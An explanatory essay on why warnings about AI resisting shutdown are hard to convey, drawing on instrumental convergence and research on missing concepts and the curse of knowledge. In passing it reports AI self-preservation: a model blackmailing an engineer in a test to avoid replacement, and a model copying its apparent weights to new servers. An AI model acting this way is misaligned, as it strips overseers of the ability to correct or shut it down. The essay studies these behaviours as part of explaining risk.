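# Why it is hard to convey a new technology's risks to people who lack the concepts for it

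## What a listener needs to know before a warning about AI makes sense

People interpret warnings about a new technology using ideas they already have. Specialists in climate change, nuclear weapons and nanotechnology have had to describe dangers to audiences who did not understand how those dangers arise. More recently, researchers and company heads have warned that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but many listeners seem to think of something else, such as a software fault or the plot of a film. One explanation is that these listeners lack the concepts they need to reason about the warning. A rival explanation is that they understand it well enough but think it is wrong or distrust the people giving it.

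A good example of the difficulty is the warning that an AI system might resist being switched off, even though nobody programmed it to resist and it is neither conscious nor hostile. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained this to general readers in a 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, using the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. This trait follows from having a purpose at all, and Russell wrote that it is neither innate nor something people put there.

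The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, traces the worry to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. The report lists resisting shutdown among the things a system might do if its goals conflict with its developers' intentions. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on the "tendencies toward self-preservation and deception" he saw in the newest systems.

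### Five ideas inside one sentence

Saying that "nobody programmed it to" do something makes sense only to a listener who knows that engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. As Stuart Russell explained to a United States Senate subcommittee in 2023 (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*), they set up a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, then run a training process that makes quintillions of small changes to those numbers to improve the network's performance on vast amounts of data. The resulting system behaves in whatever ways the training happened to favour, which can include ways no one asked for. A listener who pictures ordinary software assumes that somebody wrote an instruction for everything the machine does, and so takes the warning to be about a careless engineer's bug or a malicious hacker. Many people start from that picture. *How do people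 think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, found that a third thought programmers had written down rules for how the system should write. Only 39% chose the accurate answer, that it had learned from huge amounts of text.

The developers also cannot read the finished system to find out what it will do. Russell told the senators that developers can inspect every number inside it, but that the numbers are largely impossible to understand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of these models as poorly understood. A listener who doesn't know this may accept that training produced the behaviour and then reasonably ask why the company does not find the dangerous part and delete it. The warning then sounds like a complaint about negligence. The usual phrase, "black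 box", may add to the misunderstanding, since an outsider can easily take it to mean a trade secret that the company knows and will not publish.

Resisting also takes the ability to act. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task, with little human instruction along the way. It doesn't need a body to do this. Russell pointed out in 2023 that AI systems could already send email, buy goods and services online and hire people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a laboratory study in which researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights (the adjustable numbers). Given the opportunity, the model copied them to new servers. Escaping shutdown would look roughly like this for an AI system. A person who knows AI only as a chat window that answers and then waits can see nothing in it that could resist, so the warning sounds silly or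 they assume it is about robots.

A listener also needs to know what AI researchers mean by "goal". They say a system pursues a goal when its actions tend to bring about some result, whether or not it has any inner experience. A navigation app works towards a destination. A chess program works towards checkmate and beats people without disliking them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise defines deception and the evasion of oversight purely by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious.

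People who don't know that an AI can be dangerous without being conscious fall back on film plots. Russell complained in a footnote to his testimony that films such as *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* make the sudden arrival of consciousness look like the main problem, when the problem is competence. A web post, *Growing Concerns as AI Technology Accelerates*, describes Bengio as warning of signs of "consciousness or 'self-preservation'", as if the two were the same. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, an adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, says some British parliamentarians also assume that a system must be conscious or evil before it can scheme.

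The people giving the warning are partly to blame for this. In his article, Russell calls the robot's incentive a "wish" to preserve its existence. Stephen Omohundro, who set out an early version of the argument in 2008, wrote of "basic AI drives". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has to explain that this phrase refers to behavioural tendencies rather than biological instincts or felt motives.

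The last idea supplies the reason for resisting: staying switched on helps with most goals. This is one case of instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists the four that Omohundro proposed: becoming more efficient, protecting the goal from changes, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes the shutdown case as a comparison. A system's goal favours staying on when

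$$V(\pi_{\text{cont}} \mid h) > V(\pi_{\text{stop}} \mid h)$$

Here $V$ is how well a course of action scores on whatever the system is pursuing, $h$ is the situation so far, $\pi_{\text{cont}}$ is the policy of keeping itself running and $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ is the policy of accepting the interruption. Suppose the coffee robot has a 0.9 chance of delivering the cup if it stays on and a 0 chance if it stops. Its goal then favours staying on. This result doesn't depend on fear, and it would usually be the same if the robot's task were forecasting the weather instead of delivering coffee. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) stresses that survival is a means to many ends. The worry therefore does not require a machine that values survival for itself.

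Writing the argument out also shows where it can fail. If the robot has already delivered the coffee, or a second robot can take over, staying on gains it nothing. The goal may also favour accepting an authorised interruption. Even a system whose goal favours staying on needs some way to prevent the shutdown. Russell based his own remedy on this. A robot that aims to serve human values but is unsure what they are has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a person reaching for it is evidence that the robot is about to do something wrong. So the warning is about what certain designs might do if nobody prevents it. A listener who has the other four ideas but lacks this one will wonder why a coffee machine would care about being switched off, and the easiest answer is to go back to assuming it has a survival instinct.

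### Missing words, missing facts and missing concepts

If a listener lacks only a word or a fact, a short definition or a single sentence is enough to supply it. Someone who has never heard the phrase "instrumental convergence" may still see at once why a robot cannot fetch coffee after it is shut down. Someone else may not have heard that Anthropic's Claude 4 chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, in a test scenario that Bengio cited.

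A missing concept does more damage than a missing word or fact, because it changes how the listener understands the words and facts they do have. A listener who has no concept of a goal without feelings will probably conclude, on learning about the blackmail, that the machine was frightened or spiteful, and so miss the warning. People can also pick up a word without the concept behind it. AI researchers call it "hallucination" when a system makes something up. The word is now widely used, but 21% of respondents in the Searchlight and Tavern survey thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind.

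*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) gives an example of people gaining a concept. Students explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or nonsensical text, both before and after training a small model themselves. Across 162 pairs of answers, misconceptions, such as the belief that the model searches the web, fell from 37 mentions to 10, and students now often blamed too little training data. That idea is useful because it implies that more data should improve the text. But the researchers counted explanations, which are weaker evidence of understanding than correct predictions about an unfamiliar system, and they concede that the students still understood less than an expert would.

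Those students revised their mental model, the working picture of how something functions that a person uses to predict what it will do. In the survey, 45% thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Someone with that model would blame a wrong answer on a wrong entry and think that switching the system off is like closing a filing cabinet. Informed people can have faulty models too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that people, including researchers and policymakers, hold folk theories of AI alongside technical accounts.

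Inferential distance is the number of steps of background knowledge and argument between a claim and what the listener already accepts. *Inferential Distance*, by Alexander, Ruby and colleagues, uses the evidence for evolution as an example. A physicist who had never heard of the theory could follow the evidence quickly, but someone with no scientific background would first have to learn what counts as evidence. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that speakers habitually underestimate the distance. For the switch-off warning, the distance might be one step for a researcher who trains agents and five for someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine.

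A listener who lacks the concepts behind a warning about AI will usually interpret it through a frame, a familiar way of seeing a subject. The frame shapes what the listener thinks the problem is, who is responsible and what would fix it.

| What the listener hears | The problem | Who is responsible | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug | Faulty code | The engineer who wrote it | A patch |
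| A hacker | Sabotage or a break-in | A criminal or a hostile state | Better security, arrests |
| A film plot | A machine that wakes up and turns on people | The machine | Nothing, since it is fiction |
| The warning as intended | Behaviour that training produced and nobody chose | Those who train the system and those who give it access | Better training and testing, limits on what the system can reach |

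A warning that alarms listeners can still lead them to the wrong response if they misunderstand it. A legislator who thinks a warning about AI is about hackers may fund better defenses against break-ins, which do little about an AI system whose owner has already given it access.

### Four ways a warning can fail

Sometimes the listener does not understand the warning, for want of one or more of the five ideas.

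Some listeners understand a warning about AI and still reject it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) quotes the claim of instrumental convergence exactly but disputes the conclusions people draw from it. An agent may have several goals at once, and a means that serves one may not serve them all. If a robot sent to fetch coffee also aims to respect its owner's wishes, fighting over the off switch helps it fetch the coffee but defeats the other aim. An article at Human Progress gives a fair explanation of why even a machine that makes weather forecasts might come to protect itself, but its title says that real AIs, unlike the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, are not afraid to die. Many specialists, who already know the relevant concepts, are sceptical too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some experts think loss of control (a situation in which people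 can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system) is implausible, either because AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch the danger in time.

A warning can also fail because the listener does not trust its source. When company heads call their own product dangerous, listeners may suspect them of advertising its power to investors. García Martínez heard that reply in Parliament.

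A listener can understand the warning, believe it and trust the speaker, but have no time for it or see nothing to do about it. A member of Parliament with only a few staff, most of them busy with constituents, may put it aside.

This section covers the first of these failures, which is hard to observe because all four can produce the same dismissive response. For example, Inverse printed a reply from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said that AI would be a tool for the next 25 years and so would have no "self-preservation instinct". Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, answered in the same article with the example of a learning thermostat that might act as if it had such an instinct, purely to control the room's temperature. Etzioni may have taken self-preservation to mean an instinct when others meant a means to a goal. Or he may have understood the concept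 and doubted that anyone would soon build a machine to which it applied. The quotation fits both readings, though the second is likelier for a computer scientist of his standing.

Evidence that listeners lack the concepts therefore has to rule out the other three explanations, so disbelief alone is not enough. It would help to show that listeners cannot restate the argument, or that they predict the wrong behaviour in a new case. It would be stronger evidence if their response changed once they had the concept, while the speaker, the amount of time and the proposed remedy stayed the same. Agreement needs checking just as carefully, since a person who expects machines to wake up and hate us will tell a pollster that AI is dangerous without understanding any of the five ideas.

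## Theories of how missing concepts block a message

To test whether listeners lack a concept, a researcher must predict what people do without it and what changes when they learn it. Four lines of work offer such predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky blames speakers for leaving out steps their audience needs. Social psychologists who follow Serge Moscovici study how groups sort an unfamiliar thing into a familiar category. Researchers who study learning explain why people keep using a wrong category after being corrected, and those who study hypocognition, the lack of a concept, explain why people don't notice that they lack one.

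### Speakers who go back only one step

In his 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Yudkowsky supposes that human minds evolved in hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people. These bands had no writing or specialised disciplines, so everyone in a band knew roughly the same things. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why they should drink water. A speaker would have to explain one new concept at most. A person who made a claim with no obvious support there was probably lying or foolish, and a person who couldn't see an obvious point was foolish or stubborn. Yudkowsky thinks people still judge each other this way.

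Yudkowsky's example is a biologist who defends evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. This persuades physicists, but other people find it only mildly interesting, because simplicity has never helped them much in understanding office politics or fixing a car. The biologist has explained one step of the reasoning behind the conclusion, but this audience needed two or more. The biologist looks arrogant for treating the remark as decisive, and concludes that non-scientists are idiots. Admitting that the audience lacks the background makes things worse, since Yudkowsky expects people to take any hint of special background knowledge as condescension.

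A warning about AI can fail in the same way. A researcher might say that a system would resist being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task. This explanation goes back only one step in the reasoning, and a listener who needed more steps may conclude that spending too long with machines has distorted the researcher's judgment.

On this account, listeners can distrust a speaker because the warning skipped steps they needed to follow it, and their distrust should fade if the same speaker supplies those steps. This complicates the rival theory that people reject warnings because they distrust the source. A survey taken after the warning can show that listeners distrust the speaker, but not whether the distrust or the confusion came first.

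Yudkowsky's evolutionary premise is conjecture. He offers no evidence about how Stone Age people talked, and people in some small communities follow advice that nobody can justify. *Hypocognition* (Wu and Dunning, 2018), a review of research on missing concepts, describes Fijian women who avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. The habit protects their babies from toxins, but the women give either no reason for it or a fanciful one. Fijian villagers today are not a prehistoric band, but their example shows that a community can keep accepting unsupported claims without dismissing the people who make them.

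The rest of the account doesn't depend on the premise. Speakers might skip steps because they underestimate how long explaining takes, as people do with most tasks, or because of the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how much others know. Whatever the cause, researchers can test whether speakers skip steps by experimenting on people alive today.

A more serious weakness is that the account gives speakers no way to tell a good argument with many steps from a bad one. A crank whose listeners don't understand his elaborate theory can also blame inferential distance. Yudkowsky chose an example in which the speaker is right. A campaigner who expects a long enough explanation to persuade every doubter has adopted the deficit model, the assumption that the public disagrees with experts mainly because it lacks information.

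### The arithmetic of six steps

Suppose the switch-off warning takes six steps: the five ideas behind it and the inference that combines them. Suppose also that 80% of an audience would follow each step if someone tested it alone. If following one step makes a person neither more nor less likely to follow another, the share who follow all six is

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

If an explanation has six steps and each listener has an 80% chance of understanding each one, independently of the others, about 26% of listeners will understand all six. Explaining one step so well that everybody understands it raises that figure only to 33%. Raising the chance for every step to 90% roughly doubles the original 26%, to 53%.

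The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and they probably aren't. People who follow one step often follow the next, because both draw on the same background. Imagine that half the audience follow every step without trouble and the other half follow each with probability 0.6. The average for each step is still 0.8, but the share who reach the end is now

$$\frac{1 + 0.6^6}{2} \approx 0.52$$

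If the same 80% follow everything, then 80% reach the end.

The true figure could also be lower than 26%, because the steps may call on different backgrounds. A programmer might accept that training produced a behaviour nobody wrote but resist the idea of a goal without feelings, while a philosopher might accept the second idea and resist the first. If each step lost a different fifth of the audience, nobody would be left after the fifth step. Tiredness would also lower the figure, since people are less likely to follow an idea when it is the sixth new one in a row than when they hear it fresh.

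The number of steps also depends on how someone divides the explanation. A teacher could split the idea that training produces behaviour into three steps. The calculation therefore shows how quickly small losses accumulate, but 26% is not an estimate for a real audience.

The same calculation also applies to a listener who understands everything. Someone who follows all six steps, and thinks each has an independent 80% chance of being true, should think the whole argument is only 26% likely to hold. If a quarter of a room is persuaded, the others may have failed to follow the argument, or they may have followed it and had doubts.

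### A familiar category and a picture

Moscovici thought that listeners who miss a step in an explanation end up with a different idea, rather than simply getting lost. In *La psychanalyse, son image et son public* (1961), he studied how the French public and press had interpreted psychoanalysis. He concluded that groups make a strange idea familiar through two processes, anchoring and objectification.

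Anchoring means placing an unfamiliar thing in a familiar category. (The anchoring bias in numerical estimates is unrelated.) Many French people grouped psychoanalysis with religious confession, since in both a person tells private troubles to someone with authority. Objectification means turning an abstraction into an image or a thing. For example, the "complex", a term in Freud's theory, became a thing that people had and their friends could spot.

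A category comes with expectations, so someone who thinks of psychoanalysis as a kind of confession already knows what the analyst is for and may never feel the need for the theory. Moscovici called the result a social representation, a shared picture that a group builds through conversation and the media. His account predicts that people who lack a concept will share a definite idea of their own, and that groups with different categories will form different ideas. The French press of the 1950s fits this prediction, since Communist papers attacked psychoanalysis as American ideology, while Catholic papers tried to fit the parts they could accept into their own teaching.

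Later researchers applied the theory to new technology. In Eurobarometer surveys in the 1990s, many Europeans agreed that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified ones do. Wolfgang Wagner and colleagues interpreted such answers as objectification, with people picturing a gene as a foreign object that scientists put into a tomato. People can place AI in categories as different as weapons and film robots. The off switch in Stuart Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot is also a case of objectification. It makes loss of control easy to picture, but it may leave people thinking that safety is a matter of guarding a button.

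Frederic Bartlett had found something similar in the laboratory decades earlier. As Wu and Dunning recount, British volunteers read a Canadian aboriginal legend about a war between ghosts, then passed it on through a chain of retellings. The ghosts soon disappeared from the story, and spiritual wounds became physical ones. Forgetting could explain the missing ghosts, but not why the wounds changed. The chain probably exaggerates the effect, because each person hears only the previous version. Still, warnings about AI often spread this way, from researcher to reporter to reader to friend.

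The theory's weak point is that it explains people's comparisons after they make them but doesn't predict whether the public will think of AI as a weapon or a household appliance. Almost any comparison counts as anchoring, so it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the theory. The psychologist Gustav Jahoda criticized this vagueness in 1988. Anchoring isn't always a mistake. Experts also learn about new things by comparing them with old ones, and a listener who compares AI to a weapon may have noticed a real similarity.

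### Facts that fit the wrong category

Researchers who study conceptual change, meaning the revision of a concept rather than the addition of facts, find that people who have put something in the wrong category often leave it there even after hearing facts that contradict it. Michelene Chi, a psychologist who studies learning, argues that the most stubborn errors in science lessons are errors of category. Pupils tend to think of electric current as a substance, like water, that the battery stores and the bulb uses up, whereas physicists think of it as a process. A pupil who hears that current flows all the way round the circuit can keep the old idea by imagining that the substance comes out of the bulb weaker than it went in. Other mistakes are much easier to correct; for example, a pupil who thinks the heart has three chambers only needs to hear that it has four.

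In *Mental Models of the Earth* (1992), Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer described how children can accept a fact while keeping a mistaken belief that conflicts with it. They interviewed 60 American schoolchildren, who had heard from adults that the earth is round, though the ground looked flat to them. Some believed in two earths, a flat one where people live and a round one up in the sky. Others thought people live on flat ground inside a hollow ball.

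People can interpret news about AI in the same way. When they hear about the model that copied what it took to be its own code to new servers, one person may attribute the behavior to a programmer and another to a wish to live. Both have understood what happened, but each may now feel surer of the category they started with.

This account therefore predicts that facts will help a listener only once they have the right category. James Slotta and Chi tested this in *Helping Students Understand Challenging Topics in Science Through Ontology Training* (2006). One group of students worked through a computer lesson on emergent processes, in which many small interactions produce an overall pattern. A control group did a computer task that taught nothing about such categories. Both groups then studied the same text on electricity, and the students who had taken the lesson explained electric current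 better. This is good evidence that a concept can change what people get from the same message. But the students had no reason to resist the conclusion, whereas a legislator or a company might have one in the case of AI.

Other researchers doubt that learners hold such firm categories. Gavin Nobes and colleagues (2003) asked 167 British children to choose between plastic models of the earth and to answer forced-choice questions. The children's answers looked like scattered bits of knowledge, with no sign of the consistent wrong models that Vosniadou and Brewer had reported. If adults' ideas about AI are equally scattered, one good example might be enough to shift them. Ayush Gupta, David Hammer and Edward Redish (2010) pointed out that physicists also talk about heat as if it were a flowing substance when that is convenient. AI researchers similarly write about a system's "drives".

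Another problem with applying this research to AI is that specialists disagree on whether future AI systems will be tools or something more like agents with their own goals. A researcher who counts "it's just a tool" as a misconception therefore takes a side in that dispute. In physics, by contrast, a teacher can safely mark a pupil's category for electric current as wrong, because physicists agree on what current is.

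### People who do not notice what they lack

According to the theory of hypocognition, people usually don't know when they lack a concept, so they don't know to ask about it. The anthropologist Robert Levy introduced the idea in 1973, after studying people in Tahiti. According to Wu and Dunning, he noticed that Tahitians who had suffered a painful loss expressed no long-term grief, but said vaguely that they were sick or felt strange. Peaceful Societies (2006), an online encyclopedia, adds that Levy spoke fluent Tahitian and spent two years in one village holding long, open-ended conversations. He knew that his neighbours might hide or adjust what they told him.

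Wu and Dunning use the term "totality illusion" for the feeling of having the whole picture. They demonstrate it with a short passage about a man who shaves, puts on a conservative tie, reads the newspaper carefully and discusses buying a washing machine with his wife. The passage seems clear. They then suggest that the man is unemployed and ask readers to reread it. The newspaper and the washing machine now mean something different, though readers didn't feel that anything was missing the first time. Similarly, most people with red-green colour blindness don't find out they have it until well into adulthood.

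People who lack a concept substitute what they already know. Wu and Dunning cite surveys in which respondents opposed an "American Trade Act" that did not exist, apparently because the name reminded them of foreign imports. A definition may not help much. English speakers who hear a definition of *amae*, a Japanese word for the pleasure of presuming on someone's indulgence, may believe they understand it but miss most of what it means to a Japanese speaker. In *Concept-Shaped Holes Can Be Impossible To Notice*, Scott Alexander writes that he can't tell whether he understood "consumerism" at once because it is easy or whether he has only a superficial understanding of it.

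If this is right, a listener who lacks the concept of a goal without feelings will nod when the speaker says that a system "pursues a goal", ask no questions and leave feeling well informed. If the speaker asks whether everything made sense, the listener will say yes.

People may also lean too heavily on the concepts they do have, which Levy called hypercognition. Wu and Dunning describe a study in which cardiologists were more likely than infectious disease specialists to diagnose heart disease, and infectious disease specialists were more likely than some other specialists to diagnose infections. Doctors without a specialty did best. People who warn about AI can make this mistake too. A researcher who has spent years thinking about instrumental convergence may see it in an odd result that a simple bug would explain.

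Much of the evidence for hypocognition compares experts with beginners. Inexperienced doctors spot three fewer findings on each lung X-ray than experienced ones do. But experienced doctors have also had more practice, so missing concepts may explain only part of the gap. A study of Arabic letters, which Wu and Dunning also cite, tried to measure that part. Novices were slower and less accurate than experts at judging whether two letters were identical. The experts' knowledge of more than the letters' shapes, such as their sounds and the strokes that make them, explained 50% of the difference in speed but only 10% of the difference in accuracy.

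Some of the examples have other explanations. Wu and Dunning open with Frederic Tudor, a Boston entrepreneur who shipped ice to Martinique in 1806 and watched it melt unsold. They say the islanders had never had a cold drink and couldn't see what ice was for. That may be true, but the islanders may also have had nowhere to keep ice, which would be a good reason not to buy it even if they understood its use.

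Inferring a missing concept from a missing word is also risky. *Indigenous Representations of Emotions* (Heelas, 1983) discusses the Chewong, a people of the Malay interior whose recorded vocabulary has only a handful of possible words for emotions, compared with about 230 in Malay. The Chewong talk about the liver instead, and may say that their liver was "tiny" when an English speaker would say they were ashamed. Signe Howell, who did the fieldwork, thought this was a way of describing inner states. Heelas used her material to argue that the Chewong were talking about behaviour and largely ignored emotions, though he also reported counterevidence from Howell, who told him that the Chewong do say "I am angry". Two anthropologists couldn't settle the question with detailed field notes, so a pollster should be wary of deciding that someone lacks the concept of AI alignment (making a system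 reliably pursue what its developers or users intend) because they don't know the word.

The claim that people can't see their own gaps is also easy to abuse. A listener who says they understand the warning but think it is wrong may be telling the truth. People may also avoid a concept on purpose. Levy believed that Tahitians deliberately left grief undeveloped as an idea to discourage people from expressing it. Someone whose job depends on AI might likewise prefer not to think about loss of control for long, and it would be hard to tell whether they had failed to understand the warning or had rejected it.

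### What should happen when someone supplies the missing steps

The four accounts can all be partly true, since a speaker may skip a step, the listener may fill the gap from a familiar category, and neither may notice. They differ most over what would fix the problem, which researchers can test.

A test of understanding has to look at people's reasons as well as their answers, because people can answer correctly without knowing the relevant concept. Wu and Dunning describe interviews with 36 students about a biology quiz. Among those who didn't know the concept a question was meant to test, 37% still reached the right answer through other reasoning rather than blind guessing. Similarly, nineteenth-century physicians who blamed disease on foul smells gave sound hygiene advice.

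The table includes the rival explanation, that listeners already understand the warning and disagree.

| Account | What goes wrong | Prediction if someone supplies the missing steps | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential distance | The speaker leaves out steps | Listeners follow the argument and find the speaker less arrogant; filling only some of the gaps helps little | Listeners who get every step are as lost as before |
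| Anchoring and objectification | The group uses a familiar category and image | Listeners fit the new steps into that category, so different groups draw different lessons | Groups with different categories reach the same understanding from the same text |
| Conceptual change | The listener has the wrong category | Facts help little until the listener learns the right category, and much more afterwards | Facts alone correct the error as well as teaching the category first |
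| Hypocognition | The listener doesn't notice that a concept is missing | A bare definition raises confidence more than understanding; a concept tied to other ideas lets listeners see what they had missed | Listeners can say accurately, beforehand, which concepts they lack |
| Understanding and disagreement | Nothing is missing | Listeners restate the argument no better than before and still reject it | Listeners restate it better and change their minds, with the same speaker and proposed remedy |

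## Experiments on speakers, listeners and technical words

Few of the experiments relevant to these predictions concern AI risk. Psychologists and economists have mostly used company earnings, songs, zips and surgical robots, because these let an experimenter control what each person knows. The results are good evidence that people misjudge both what others know and what they know themselves. They are weaker evidence about missing concepts, since the knowledgeable people in many of these studies had only an extra fact rather than an extra concept.

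### Speakers who already know the answer

The curse of knowledge got its name from an experiment on company earnings. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, credit the phrase to Robin Hogarth. They gave 51 Wharton business students analysts' reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included, and had to guess the first group's average prediction for each company. They should have ignored the actual earnings, since the first group had never seen them.

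The researchers measured how far the figure pulled each guess:

$$w = \frac{g - u}{a - u}$$

Here $g$ is an informed student's guess, $u$ is the average prediction of the uninformed students and $a$ is the actual figure. A person who ignores what they know scores 0, and one who assumes everybody knows it scores 1. For example, the chemicals company Diamond Shamrock earned $3.66 a share in 1980. If the uninformed students predicted an average of $3.46 and an informed student guessed $3.56, $w$ would be 0.5.

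Students who had seen the actual 1980 figures made guesses that leaned towards those figures, even though the researchers paid a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer. Nineteen of these University of Chicago students received only the money. Another 13 also heard the right answer after every guess, and did no better. Chicago students who had not seen the figures guessed the same quantities without any consistent error, so knowing the figures must have caused the bias.

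One of the reports suggests how this happens. It mentioned that an acquisition had cut Diamond Shamrock's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. A reader who knows about the rise may think the remark made it easy to predict, but for everyone else the remark is one detail among many. The explanation that a robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off may work the same way. It convinces AI researchers because they already know the conclusion it points to.

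Only trading in a market reduced the informed students' bias. In groups of nine, they traded assets that paid out the uninformed group's average prediction, and the bias in their guesses fell by about half. Camerer and colleagues found that the less biased traders had a fair idea that they were less biased and traded slightly more often. An organisation that warns about AI could try something similar by letting the people who best predict an audience's reactions write for that audience. Otherwise it has little reason to expect its staff to improve with practice. Speakers usually get only a polite nod as feedback, and the students in Chicago didn't correct their error even though they learned its exact size within moments.

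In a better-known experiment, described in her Stanford doctoral dissertation *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions* (1990), Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of a familiar tune for a listener. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half the tunes. In the usual account, which Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2021) repeats, listeners named 3 out of 120 (2.5%), whereas the dissertation's abstract gives 2 out of 150 (just over 1%). Both figures are far below what the tappers expected, but Newton never published the work in a journal, and most people who cite it rely on somebody else's summary.

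Newton also had observers who knew the tune but did no tapping, and they too expected listeners to recognise half of the tunes. So the tappers' estimates weren't simply due to pride in their performance. Knowing the tune was enough to produce that expectation, because a person who knows it hears the melody in their head along with the taps.

The gap is likely to be smaller in conversation. Tappers can't convey melody, which people rely on more than rhythm to recognise a tune, according to earlier research cited in Kuusi's *Tune Recognition from Melody, Rhythm and Harmony*. Someone explaining AI, by contrast, can add a step, give an example or answer a question. Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly (2002) tested ordinary speech by asking people to read ambiguous sentences aloud so that a listener would understand one particular meaning. The speakers overestimated how often they had succeeded, but by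 far less than Newton's tappers.

Later studies have found the same bias in other tasks, and very little knowledge seems to be enough to produce it. Tullis and Feder (2023), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, ran four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and estimated what share of novices would know each answer. The participants' own knowledge distorted their estimates. The paper also cites research showing that teachers consistently expect their students to know more than they do, across many ages and subjects. AI researchers who give a few public talks a year have far less practice than teachers at finding out what an audience doesn't know, so they are probably prone to the same error.

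The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), told adults about a girl who puts her violin in a container and leaves the room. While she is away, somebody moves the violin. Compared with participants who didn't know where it had gone, those who did thought she was more likely to look there, at least if it was a plausible place to look. When Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the task several times, they estimated that the true effect was less than half as large as Birch and Bloom had reported.

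### Experts who teach beginners

In all these studies, a person with one extra fact, such as a tune or an earnings figure, misjudged someone without it. It is harder to imagine lacking a concept than lacking a fact, so the bias could be worse for concepts, but these experiments didn't test that. Pamela Hinds (1999) came closer by studying skill. She asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would need to learn tasks on a mobile phone, which was then unfamiliar to many people. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. Hinds also tried to correct the experts, for instance by prompting them to remember how they had learned, but they resisted. People with intermediate skill predicted novices' times better than the experts did.

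This would suggest that someone who learned about AI risk last year should explain it instead of someone who has worked on it for twenty years, though a later experiment complicates that advice. Hinds, Michael Patterson and Jeffrey Pfeffer (2001) had experts and beginners teach novices to wire an electronic circuit. The experts used more abstract statements and fewer concrete ones. Novices did better with a beginner's instructions when they had to build the same circuit as their instructor, but better with an expert's when they had to build a different one.

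A warning about AI is closer to the second task, because it is meant to help a legislator judge systems that don't exist yet. A listener who knows the problem only from the coffee robot's off switch may not recognise it in a program that manages a power grid. The beginner's concrete account is easier to follow, but the expert's abstractions carry over better to new cases. Still, these novices had wires in front of them and found out at once whether a circuit worked, and nobody can give listeners that kind of hands-on feedback about loss of control.

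### Listeners who think they understand

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a helicopter. The participants rated their understanding lower after trying to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. The first group was only 16 graduate students at Yale, but Rozenblit and Keil found the same drop in further studies and called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

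To check whether any difficult test would make people rate their knowledge lower, the two psychologists gave similar tests on other subjects, including the capitals of countries, the plots of films and procedures such as baking biscuits. Ratings fell much less, or not at all. People seem to judge fairly well which facts and stories they know but overestimate how well they can explain a mechanism, perhaps partly because they can see and name the parts of a device and mistake this for knowing what the parts do.

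This supports the hypocognition theory's claim that listeners don't notice which concepts they lack. It also suggests that someone giving a briefing could quickly check a listener's understanding by asking them to explain why the system would resist being switched off. The attempt would show both people where the listener's explanation stops. AI researchers could try this on themselves too, since someone can know the phrase "instrumental convergence" without being able to work through the argument.

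Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) found that people can feel they understand something because others understand it. Participants read about made-up natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock. They rated their own understanding higher if they read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, though they never saw the explanation. The effect went away when the explanation was secret. People who assume that AI companies understand their products may feel surer about AI for the same reason. If so, telling them that developers can't explain what a model will do should make them less sure. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't test beliefs about AI.

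It would help campaigners if people became more open to persuasion after discovering a gap in their understanding. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) reported a similar effect. They asked Americans to explain how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. The participants then rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Participants who instead gave reasons for their positions did not become more moderate.

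Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications, fixing their method and analysis beforehand. As in the original research, trying to explain a policy made people admit that they understood it less well than they had thought, but it didn't moderate their positions. So there is good evidence for the illusion, but not that exposing it makes opinions more moderate. This matters for the rival theory that people reject warnings because they disagree. A sceptic who finds that he can't explain instrumental convergence may become humbler about his knowledge but stay just as sceptical, perhaps because he never based his opinion on the mechanism.

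### Technical words and their definitions

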